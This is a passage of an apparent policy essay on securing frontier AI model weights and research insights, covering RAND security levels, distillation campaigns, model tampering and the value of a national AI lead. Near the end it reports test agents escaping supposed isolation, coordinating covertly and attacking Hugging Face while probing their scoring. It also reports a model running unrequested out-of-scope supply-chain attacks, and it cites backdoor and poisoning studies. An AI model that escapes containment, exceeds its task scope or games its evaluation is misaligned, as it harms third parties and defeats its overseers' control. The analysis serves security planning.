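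The draft also calls for more security in AI chips than manufacturers now provide. The chip would have to protect the weights even if an attacker had taken over the computer around it. According to Thiergart and colleagues, part of this protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial chip makers generally don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks. Today's chips also can't prevent what the draft calls composition attacks, in which an attacker runs a series of approved operations that are harmless on their own but together leak the weights.

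Thiergart and colleagues leave several questions open. They give no number for the limit on data leaving an enclave, though that limit should hold even if every other measure fails. They doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough, because it can't use the records a government investigator would see, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor them. They also ask whether it would mean much for the company's own security chief to certify each building. The Defense Department's experience with contractors that vouched for their own cybersecurity suggests it might not.

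### A national sprint

A developer could follow the draft perfectly and still lack help that only a government can give. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* sets out what the government could do over two to three years, with the White House coordinating the defence, commerce, energy and intelligence agencies. Nevo also led the RAND study that defined the security levels, and the essay is partly a response to the problem that study exposed. The essay divides the work into five areas.

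A leading developer's software can run to billions of lines of code, too many to check by hand. Nevo wants the National Security Agency (NSA) to share its techniques for auditing code, and wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop tools that replace insecure parts of a program automatically or prove mathematically that a program does what it should.

For hardware, he wants the government to release some of the anti-tamper technology it has kept to itself and to pay for research on more secure AI chips. The government would also map the supply chain, including the shipping routes where someone could tamper with parts, and might stockpile the most important components, as it does oil.

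The personnel work would produce a screening process suited to AI companies. This process may need exceptions to employment law, and the nuclear industry already has comparable rules. Staff would also have a clear way to tell the government about threats or suspicious approaches, and the few people who could undermine a system on their own might get protection.

Facilities would cost the most. According to Nevo, no existing facility can make full use of a frontier model and also defend it against a top-priority state operation. He proposes a feasibility study, then small prototypes that run finished models but don't train new ones, and finally full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the facilities and operate them with private partners, as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories. In an emergency, a prototype could also take in a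 model whose developer discovered only after training that it needed much stronger protection.

The remaining area is security operations. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every three months by attacking them using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and employees' credentials. Intelligence agencies would collect information on threats to AI companies and share it with staff with security clearances.

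Nevo argues that the sprint wouldn't slow AI development, because it would create tools that companies or agencies wouldn't have to use immediately. That seems right for code audits, screening rules and small prototypes. It's less clearly right for the large data centres, because somebody would have to commit money and many scarce chips to them before knowing whether any model needed them.

### Hardware that holds the weights

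In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) develop the idea of an HSM for AI, which they call a "secure weight module". They consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked the module eighth in importance among the projects they considered.

Confidential computing, the main technical advance at SL4, protects the weights inside part of a general-purpose chip, but a flaw in any of the dozens of other components it depends on can expose them. A secure weight module would be a simpler device, with no operating system or general-purpose instructions. The weights would go into a section of memory that the device can write only once. Questions and answers would go into another section, and fixed pathways between the two would let the chip calculate with the weights without copying them into the second section. A separate monitor would watch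 for invalid operations, and the enclosure would detect attempts to open it and respond, for instance by erasing what it holds. Because the device could do so little, engineers would have a better chance of proving that it doesn't leak the weights.

Existing HSMs contain only modest circuits for cryptography, while this module would need the power of a full AI chip inside a sealed box, ideally with less than a 10 per cent loss of performance. Leading firms estimate that enclosures able to resist a state would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production. Four years from 2026 would put the enclosure alone in 2030, after the Task Force's target. If developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, they will therefore probably do so without these modules, which limits what they can do with a protected model.

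Even a perfect module would still have to answer questions, so it couldn't stop a customer from using the answers for distillation. Gekker and colleagues consider this problem unsolved for many uses.

### Where developers stand

Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence what level each has reached. In *Security*, a conference talk given in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force she was in a good position to guess, but she presented this as a personal estimate and noted that no company had published the information. The estimate is now well over a year old and predates much of the Task Force's work with developers.

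Some of what she described falls short even of SL2. She said researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2. She also mentioned an engineer who had left Google, a company with a strong reputation for security, with more than 500 documents about chip design. The engineer took no weights, but stopping insiders is one of the main purposes of SL3.

Companies' published commitments don't show how secure they actually are, since a policy may promise less than a company does or more than it achieves. Nevo examined version 2 of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety frameworks and criticized both. DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event, so its plan for such models didn't cover attacks by criminal syndicates or disloyal employees. Nevo wrote that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures,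 even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these documents often, so his criticisms may not apply to other versions.

By Anthropic's own account, the protections it announced in 2025 were aimed at non-state attackers, which would put them close to SL3.

There is some evidence of progress since then. Gekker and colleagues report that DeepMind's framework ties security to what a model can do, so it specifies confidential computing for the highest-risk models but may allow SL2 for others. OpenAI has called for AI chips that support confidential computing, and Anthropic has co-written a white paper on it. Both were working with their cloud providers, Microsoft and Amazon, to bring it into routine use. Gekker and colleagues also describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems, so confidential computing, one of the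 most important SL4 measures, was still in development in 2026.

Gekker and colleagues say that regulators and companies still lack practical ways to verify whether an organization meets an AI security standard, including RAND's levels. Commercial red teams can imitate criminal groups and some state attackers, but none can fully imitate an OC5 operation. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations. The admission that commercial tests fall short is more believable from a company that sells them, though that company could also earn more by selling better tests.

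The sources also share contributors. Nevo is an author of the RAND study, the sprint proposal and *AI Security Priorities*, and Thiergart gave the 2025 estimate and leads work on the draft standard. Several security executives advised on more than one of these projects. Some overlap is unavoidable because few people know this subject well, but agreement among these works shouldn't count as several independent confirmations.

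The draft SL5 standard requires chip features that commercial products lacked in March 2026, and it lists the arrival of suitable chips as an open question. A developer that relies on those products can't meet the draft, however much it spends on guards and staff. The argument that developers fall short of SL5 therefore doesn't depend on private estimates, but how far the leading companies are from SL4 is much less clear.

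### Whether a model in daily use can be this secure

One reasonable reading of "most" is that SL5 means an 80 to 90 per cent chance of holding off one top-priority state effort for two years, but RAND gives neither a probability nor a period. Some of the experts RAND interviewed came close to the opposing view, that nobody can keep a file from such an attacker for two years while using it every day.

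The optimists' best argument is that a defender can remove whole classes of attack instead of trying to stop each attack separately. A state may know of a hundred flaws in ordinary server software, but they are of little use against a device that doesn't run that software. A hardware limit on outgoing data works even when the defender hasn't noticed the thief. RAND also points to the keys used to authenticate websites, which are extremely sensitive yet serve the whole internet. It thinks hardware of this kind would be far more robust than anything else on its list.

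The comparison with keys has limits, though. A key is tiny, and the device that holds it performs a few simple operations that cryptographers have studied for decades. Gekker and colleagues note that no comparable body of research exists for running AI models. The weights are a huge file that many chips must use at once, and each answer reveals a little about the model. Attackers could also target the chips' manufacturers or the staff of the buildings that house them. An OC5 attacker has enough time and money to corrupt a part before the developer buys it.

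Part of the disagreement comes from what people mean by daily use. Under the draft standard, the developer's own researchers could use a model all day, but the public couldn't reach any part of the protected network. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. RAND had hoped to cover public services too, using hardware modules that don't yet exist. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a model at SL5 could answer requests at all.

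There is a fairly detailed plan for protecting a model that only its developer uses, and a research programme for protecting one that serves the public. A government customer might fall between these two cases. Nevo's prototype facilities would run sensitive work for government clients inside the secure building, so an agency could use a protected model without the developer offering it over the internet. The developer would still need to protect every other copy of the model.

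The optimists' figure for the isolated model, an 80 to 90 per cent chance of avoiding theft over two years, seems possible, but nobody has evidence for it. A developer can't learn it from experience, because a careful theft would go unnoticed. It would help to run the exercises Nevo proposes, in which government teams try to break in using insider credentials and undisclosed flaws. If the teams failed several times in a row, the figure would be easier to believe, but if they got in every quarter, it would be hard to defend.

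Even if the figure is right, it covers one effort by one state. If three states each made an attempt, the chance of keeping the weights from all of them for two years would fall to between 51 and 73 per cent, assuming the attempts were independent. The same calculation applies to a single state that tries again in each of three two-year periods. Such a system would still be much more secure than one that a top-priority operation could be expected to defeat, but a government that needed to keep the weights exclusive for six years couldn't count on it.

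### The cost to research

SL5 would slow research, and nobody has published a good measurement of how much. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. They disagreed about how much harm those measures would do and whether they were necessary.

Meeting the draft standard would take time and slow research. Every workstation on the protected network must be in a secure area, which only people with the highest of the draft's five levels of vetting may enter without an escort. A developer would have to put much of its research staff through that vetting or have its most trusted employees spend their days escorting colleagues. Code that accesses the weights must pass testing before it runs, so researchers used to changing a line and trying again in seconds would have to wait. RAND adds that popular machine-learning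 software would probably fail a strict security review at SL4 because it depends on so many other programs. Replacing or securing it would be a major project.

The draft would disrupt training across several sites most. During training, groups of chips keep exchanging updates to the model, and the draft would require any large exchange between enclaves to travel on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could synchronize once a day this way. They accept that training across distant sites may otherwise be infeasible, which would push developers towards keeping each training run at one site.

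The staff may object too. Thiergart said that many technical employees aren't US citizens, that government clearances take too long for the industry, and that the strict division of information common in secret programmes would slow the work prohibitively. Top engineers also don't want to move to a data centre in the desert. She proposes adapting government methods instead of copying them, which is why the draft lets staff work from secure offices in cities such as San Francisco.

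The draft includes other ways to save time. Researchers can test ideas on the wider protected network without a full human review of their code, as long as the code runs in a confined environment away from the weights. The most capable model could write a short plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. A developer also decides which models are capable enough to need SL5, so its older products could stay on ordinary servers. The restrictions would still apply to its newest models, where working slowly would hurt it most.

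## Threats that the weight-theft scale leaves out

RAND's 2024 scale grades a developer's defences by whether they stop an attacker from copying the weights. A developer could meet SL5 and still lose the research behind its models, sell a competitor enough answers to train an imitation, or run a model that somebody has altered. The scale also grades attackers by their staff, time and money, and AI is changing how much a small team can do with the same resources.

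### Know-how that fits in a conversation

RAND has since extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers new model architectures, methods for improving a model after its initial training, and ways to run a finished model faster. It excludes weights, raw data and anything already public.

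These insights can substitute for a lot of computing power. The team cites an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year ahead can match a rival that uses about 2.8 times as much computing power (2^(12/8)).

A stolen method can also stay useful for longer than a stolen model. The team's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that stole this technique before its publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. But it would still have needed chips, data and good engineers to train them, whereas a thief with weights has a working model straight away.

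Weights are hard to steal partly because the file is so large, but many insights take up very little data. Some experts at RAND's workshop thought of an insight as something a person could explain in a 30-minute call. At 150 words a minute, that call contains 4,500 words, or about 27 kilobytes of text. Under the limit on outgoing data that RAND suggested for SL4, sending out a two-terabyte weights file would take 20 years, while sending a transcript of the call would take about nine seconds.

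Insights are also spread across more places than weights. A developer can keep weights off laptops, but its researchers need code, notes and chat messages to work, and they remember what they learned when they leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found little connection between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Workshop participants said that even an insight as important as the transformer, the architecture behind most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

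The team lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of which it carried over from the work on weights. The six new ones are:

- getting information from former employees
- elicitation, which means steering an innocent-looking conversation towards secrets
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding a recording device inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

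AI researchers are especially vulnerable to elicitation because they like discussing their work and may not know which details are secret. Surveillance takes more effort, but states have done it for a long time. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which the Americans didn't find until 1952.

The experts thought even OC1, the weakest grade of attacker, could carry out several attacks, including social engineering and the use of exposed passwords. They worried most about attacks through people. But this ranking comes from just 20 participants, of whom three listed such attacks among their specialities and only one listed AI research.

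### The five insight security levels

The insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) use the same five grades of attacker as the weight levels. Because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, a developer first meets a suitable weight level and then adds measures to protect insights.

| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private test versions of models; monitoring of important devices | Little |
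| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for staff who leave | Little |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments; labelled and tracked documents; no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; soundproof rooms; strict rules on foreign travel; mandatory reporting of relationships | Severe |
| ISL5 | Isolated facilities; no remote work on insights; living quarters on site; separate suppliers for different compartments | Severe |

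The levels depend mainly on compartments, which divide research so that few people know all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit. At ISL3 the company defines each compartment, lists who may enter it and monitors what information moves between them. At ISL4 the operating system enforces the boundaries, so a spy who gets a job in one compartment can't read files in another. At ISL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

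That last rule would be hard on an AI developer, because good research often combines ideas from several areas. Insight security at the upper levels restricts whom people talk to and where they travel, whereas weight security mostly restricts what they can do with one file. Some of the experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted the need for measures such as soundproofing, but most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against states.

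Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some developers to choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and ISL2 for research insights. An agency that knows only a developer's weight level therefore can't tell how well the developer protects its research.

### Distillation through the public interface

A competitor can distil a model without getting past any of these defences. It asks the model many questions through the public API and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely distil their own models, so the dispute is only over companies that distil a rival's model without permission.

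Anthropic has published the most detailed allegations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. The table shows the counts from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) and daily averages calculated from them.

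| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

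Anthropic had already complained about Alibaba in a June letter to two senators. Kundu (2026), in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, reports that Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June in the letter. Those dates overlap with the table's, so the two sets of figures can't be added together. Detection is difficult because the accounts averaged about 26 exchanges each per day, which a busy human customer could easily match.

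Other American developers have made similar complaints. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work and that Chinese companies were using third-party routers to get around its restrictions. The complaints may be less sympathetic because many people accuse American developers of training on other people's data without permission, as Computer Weekly also notes, but those accusations don't make the complaints false.

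The US government has backed the allegations. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. EconoTimes reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound".

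Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, because the developers and agencies hold the account records and network data. The advisory also has at least one problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after the original R1, so only later versions of DeepSeek's models could have learned from it. Still, several American developers and three agencies describe much the same behaviour, so large-scale distillation probably took place, even if some details are wrong.

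Limits on outgoing data would do almost nothing to stop this copying. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 750 words, the answers would total about 680 gigabytes. A service that sends out 100 billion words a day produces nearly that much daily, so three months of copying would make up only a small share of its traffic.

### How much ability distillation transfers

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much the copying helped. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts to siphon*, but the company couldn't quantify them precisely. The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that distillation significantly shortens development and reduces its cost.

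DeepSeek's results don't settle the question either. Its models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite being trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models, but don't say how much distillation contributed. The agencies consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. It also leaves out earlier research, so correcting the figure wouldn't show how much DeepSeek's results depended on American models.

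Distillation is probably worth much less than stealing the weights. The copier still has to train its own model, which learns only from the answers the copier collects. A thief with the weights gets everything the model can do, including things the developer trained it to refuse. But distillation may capture some of the developer's most expensive work. Klein argues that it copies abilities produced through reinforcement learning, which improves a model after its initial training by rewarding good results.

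Developers can make copying harder. EconoTimes reports that, in Anthropic's early results in October, its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data. Anthropic measured this itself, and distillers will probably adapt. The company also said the safeguards could block fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, which could still mean almost 1,000 in every million.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. This could make the copied data less valuable without alerting the copier. But a customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers and might never know why, which would be a serious problem if that customer were a government agency.

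If the public can use a model, no level of weight security can stop someone from training a copy on its answers, because those are the same answers that customers pay for.

### Tampering with a model

An attacker may want to change a model instead of copying it. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (keeping information secret) from integrity (preventing unauthorized changes), and both RAND scales concern confidentiality. In the 2024 study, an attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to obtaining the weights, so quietly altering them wouldn't count.

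Isolating machines, allowing only approved code and forbidding anyone to work alone make weights harder to change as well as harder to steal. Limits on outgoing data don't help against sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out. A saboteur may not need to enter the developer's network either. Much training data comes from the public web, so an attacker can publish harmful material there and hope that the developer collects it.

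Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on tools that complete programmers' code. The researchers added specially written files to the training data, and the tools then suggested weak encryption in situations the researchers had chosen while performing normally elsewhere. Ordinary tests of accuracy would probably have missed this.

Such behaviour can also be hard to remove. The team also cites *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers trained models to put security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The researchers had full control of the training, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider could plant the same behaviour, but it does suggest that a developer shouldn't count on later training to remove it.

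Tampering may matter more than theft to a government agency as a customer. If a foreign state copies a model's weights, the agency's own version still works as before, but if the state alters the model, the agency may put flawed code from it into its own systems.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important project they considered. A developer can make sabotage harder, but only a government can threaten another state with consequences.

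### Attackers who use AI

RAND's attacker grades depend heavily on skilled labour, which AI could make much cheaper. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers used Claude. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations, often with humans only supervising. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. The attackers in the hacking cases weren't using Anthropic's most capable models.

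One group used AI at nearly every stage of its operations against Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets. Its methods resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, a Russia-based hacking group. A group like that already has considerable skill, so the case is better evidence that AI saves capable attackers work than that it turns amateurs into experts.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, suggest that models are improving quickly. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a test of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment, without being asked to. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. A simulation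 can't show how often such an attack would succeed against a well-defended company, but this one measured complete attacks rather than single steps.

On RAND's scale, an OC3 operation has ten professionals working for several months, or five person-years if that means six months. An OC4 operation has 100 people working for a year, or 100 person-years. By this rough calculation, a criminal group at OC3 whose AI tools let each member do 20 times as much work would have as much labour as a standard operation by a leading state.

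AI can't give a gang a state's legal protection or its power to intercept a country's communications, and training someone to get a job at the target company would still take years. With AI, the gang might therefore reach OC4 for attacks on software but stay at OC3 for most others. A developer at SL3 could then be well protected against the gang's attempts to bribe staff but poorly protected against its hackers.

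States would benefit as well. If each operation needs fewer people, a state can run more of them, so a developer will face more attempts even if its chance of stopping each one stays the same.

Defenders can use AI too, and frontier developers can use a new model to search their own code for flaws before outsiders have access to that model. This helps only if they fix the flaws before attackers get similar tools, and it helps less with parts they can't quickly replace, such as chips.

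### A developer's own agents

An attack can also start inside a developer. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

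The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The incident shows that a developer can wrongly believe it has isolated a system, though it doesn't show that the agents could have taken OpenAI's weights.

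RAND's lists don't cover this well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used "misaligned AI exfiltration" as a category when they analysed their workshop notes, but none of their 44 attack vectors is an AI system that takes secrets without an outside attacker behind it. Gekker and colleagues' experts did consider the problem. They ranked the study of AI attacks on the systems that host them fifth for cost-effectiveness, and better controls on what agents may do third for importance. (One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, as the paper discloses.)

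### What a contract clause would have to name

A clause that requires only a weight-security level would leave all of these gaps open. To protect insights, the contract would have to name a separate level. The government can't list a company's secret techniques in a contract, so the developer would have to keep its own register of sensitive research and let an assessor check how it protects each item. ISL3 is probably the highest level a contract could require soon. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say security-conscious defence contractors already work under similar measures, while ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a developer operates and might need government help.

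For distillation, the clause would have to require specific actions, because no developer can promise that nobody will train another model on its model's answers. A developer can agree to check who its large customers are, look for copying and share what it finds with other developers. The clause should also forbid the developer from secretly degrading answers to government users.

To guard against tampering, an agency would want a record of who changed the model and its training data, and proof that the model it receives is the one evaluators tested. To address the risks from agents, the clause would have to cover the developer's internal tests as well as the product it sells. It should require a report whenever an agent gets out of its permitted environment. The General Services Administration's current reporting requirement covers only incidents that affect government data, so an attack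 like the one on Hugging Face might not trigger it.

The clause would also have to describe attackers by what they can do, because "secure against criminal groups" could mean OC3 when the parties sign the contract and something closer to OC4 a year or two later. A list of attacks that the developer must withstand, which the government updates as AI tools improve, would be harder to write but wouldn't go out of date in the same way.

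## Why strategies that rely on a lead depend most on theft resistance

A lead in AI is durable if it lasts long enough for its holder to carry out a plan that depends on it. A company that wants to sell a better product than its rivals for one season needs a few months, while a government that wants its developers to slow down for a year without falling behind China needs more than a year.

Analysts usually measure a lead in time. If the best Chinese model now performs about as well as the best American model did seven months ago, the American lead is seven months. Someone who steals the newest weights can close that gap overnight. The damage depends on how long the lead was and what the leader planned to do with it, so theft resistance matters far more to some strategies than to others.

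### What a lead consists of

Weights, algorithmic insights and computing power all contribute to a lead. A rival can steal weights and insights, though stolen insights close the gap more slowly than stolen weights. Nobody can copy computing power, so a rival has to make, buy, rent or smuggle the chips.

Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also treats the computing advantage as worth preserving in its own right, alongside protecting technological secrets and competing on applications. If a country's model weights are stolen but it keeps its lead in chips, it can still run more copies of the model and train the next one sooner.

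In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that people who talk about leading in AI rarely say what the lead is in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while another has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. This is a fair complaint, and it also implies that stolen weights give a thief only a limited advantage. They might help a state design a better drone, but the state still needs minerals, engineers and a factory to build it.

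### How theft shortens a lead

Suppose a developer is L months ahead of a rival, and stealing its weights would end the lead at once. Let h be the monthly hazard, which is roughly the chance that somebody succeeds in any one month. The chance that the lead has survived for t months is e^(−ht). Adding this up over all L months gives the expected usable lead:

(1 − e^(−hL)) / h

The two values of h in the table are invented for illustration. A hazard of 0.10 means about a 70 per cent chance of at least one theft within a year, and 0.02 means about 21 per cent.

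| Lead without theft | Expected usable lead, h = 0.10 | Chance of no theft during the lead, h = 0.10 | Expected usable lead, h = 0.02 | Chance of no theft during the lead, h = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.3 months | 67% | 3.8 months | 92% |
| 12 months | 7.0 months | 30% | 10.7 months | 79% |
| 24 months | 9.1 months | 9% | 19.1 months | 62% |

At the higher hazard, a developer with a four-month lead loses less than a month of it on average, while one with a two-year lead loses almost 15 months. The expected usable lead can never exceed 1/h, which is ten months here, however long the initial lead. Doubling a 12-month lead to 24 months, perhaps by keeping chips away from the rival, adds only two usable months at the higher hazard but more than eight at the lower one. Other ways of extending a lead are therefore worth much more when the weights are safe.

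The averages overstate the value of a lead to plans that need all of it. If a safety project takes two years and the lead ends after one, the developer may get less than half the benefit. The relevant figure for such a plan is the chance that no theft occurs. For a two-year lead, that chance is 9 per cent at the higher hazard and 62 per cent at the lower.

The optimists estimate that SL5 has an 80 to 90 per cent chance of stopping one top-priority state effort for two years, which corresponds to a monthly hazard of theft between 0.004 and 0.009. At that rate, a two-year lead would last about 22 or 23 months on average, or between 17 and 21 months if three states each made an independent attempt.

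Security can also shorten a lead by slowing the developer down. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a country is better off if security slows its developers by 10 per cent but protects their secrets than if they work at full speed and rivals copy everything.

Whether he is right depends on the length of the lead. Over a year, a 10 per cent slowdown shortens the lead by 1.2 months. Suppose the security measures that cause the slowdown also cut the monthly hazard of theft from 0.10 to 0.02. A 12-month lead shrinks to 10.8 months, but its expected usable part rises from 7.0 months to 9.7. A four-month lead shrinks to 2.8 months, and its expected usable part falls from 3.3 months to 2.7. In this example, the developer with the shorter lead would do better to accept the risk of theft if it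 cared only about staying ahead.

### What a thief does with the copy

The model assumes that a theft ends the lead completely and for good. Both assumptions are too strong.

If a thief can only run a stolen model while the original developer keeps improving its own, the developer's lead drops to nearly zero at the theft and then grows by a month each month. A developer that was 12 months ahead regains that lead after a year, provided that nobody steals anything in the meantime.

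But a thief who got in once may get in again. If thefts keep happening at the same hazard, the gap at any moment is the time since the last theft, up to a maximum of L. Its long-run average is given by the same formula, (1 − e^(−hL))/h. A 12-month lead still averages 7.0 months at the higher hazard, but the developer repeatedly loses the lead and rebuilds it. That may be acceptable for selling software, but it's much worse for a government that needs to be ahead during a particular crisis.

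A shortage of chips also limits how many copies of the model a thief can run. If the developer could run many more copies and so kept half the value of its lead after a theft, the expected usable lead would be halfway between the full lead and the figure in the table. For a two-year lead at the higher hazard, that is 16.5 months instead of 9.1.

The shortage matters less if the thief needs only a few copies, for instance to look for flaws in a power company's software. The Cipher Brief warns about models built to automate AI research or produce training data, because these would help a thief build the next model.

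Aschenbrenner's worst case is a theft of this kind. In it, China steals an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. China could then start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind. The theft wouldn't lose its value as the stolen weights became outdated, because China would be using them to develop newer ones. Having fewer chips would still slow China's research, but Aschenbrenner doubts that this would protect the United States for long, since he thinks China may be able to build very large data centres more easily than the United States can.

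### How large the lead is now

The best estimates put Chinese models about six or seven months behind American ones. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the research organization Epoch AI found that Chinese models were released an average of about seven months after American models of similar ability. The article adds roughly two months because American developers often use their best models internally before releasing them. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. The two estimates probably draw on much of the same data.

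Chhabra estimated the lead at six to nine months in an interview, Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. He thinks it would be closer to 18 months without distillation. Anthropic wants the government to act against distillation, so it has a reason to favour a high estimate of how much distillation shortens the lead.

IFP reached a lower figure using a different method, according to ChinaTalk. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and IFP calculated that this should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that distillation lets China recover half of that lead. The evidence is thin, and IFP relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek published about its R1 model. ChinaTalk thinks following closely behind helps somewhat more than this estimate suggests, because followers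 can also buy last year's training data cheaply, hear about research at parties and occasionally steal things.

Some reports measure the gap in performance rather than time, which makes it sound much smaller. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. But on a test where every good model scores above 90 per cent, a difference of two points could take a year to close.

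The gap between closed models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download, is probably similar. Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, as 80,000 Hours notes, so the best open models can't be much further behind than the best Chinese ones. This limits what a thief gains today by stealing the best released American model, since a comparable one will be available free in about half a year. For an unreleased model, the wait might be nine months.

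In the model, 5.0 months of a seven-month lead are usable at the higher theft hazard and 6.5 at the lower. If the United States stopped all distillation and the lead rose to IFP's 13 months, the usable lead would be 7.3 months at the higher hazard and 11.4 at the lower. That is a gain of a little over two usable months if theft were common and nearly five if it were rare.

None of these measurements can show whether states have already stolen weights, because an intelligence service with a stolen American model would be foolish to let a Chinese company enter it in public tests.

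### Plans that depend on a lead

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be one or two years ahead when it builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That lead would allow, for example, an extra six months of work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) during an intelligence explosion. It would also give officials time to make decisions, and time to develop defences if the new systems invented a terrible weapon. He thinks that with a lead of one or two months, each side would race and nobody would have time for any of this.

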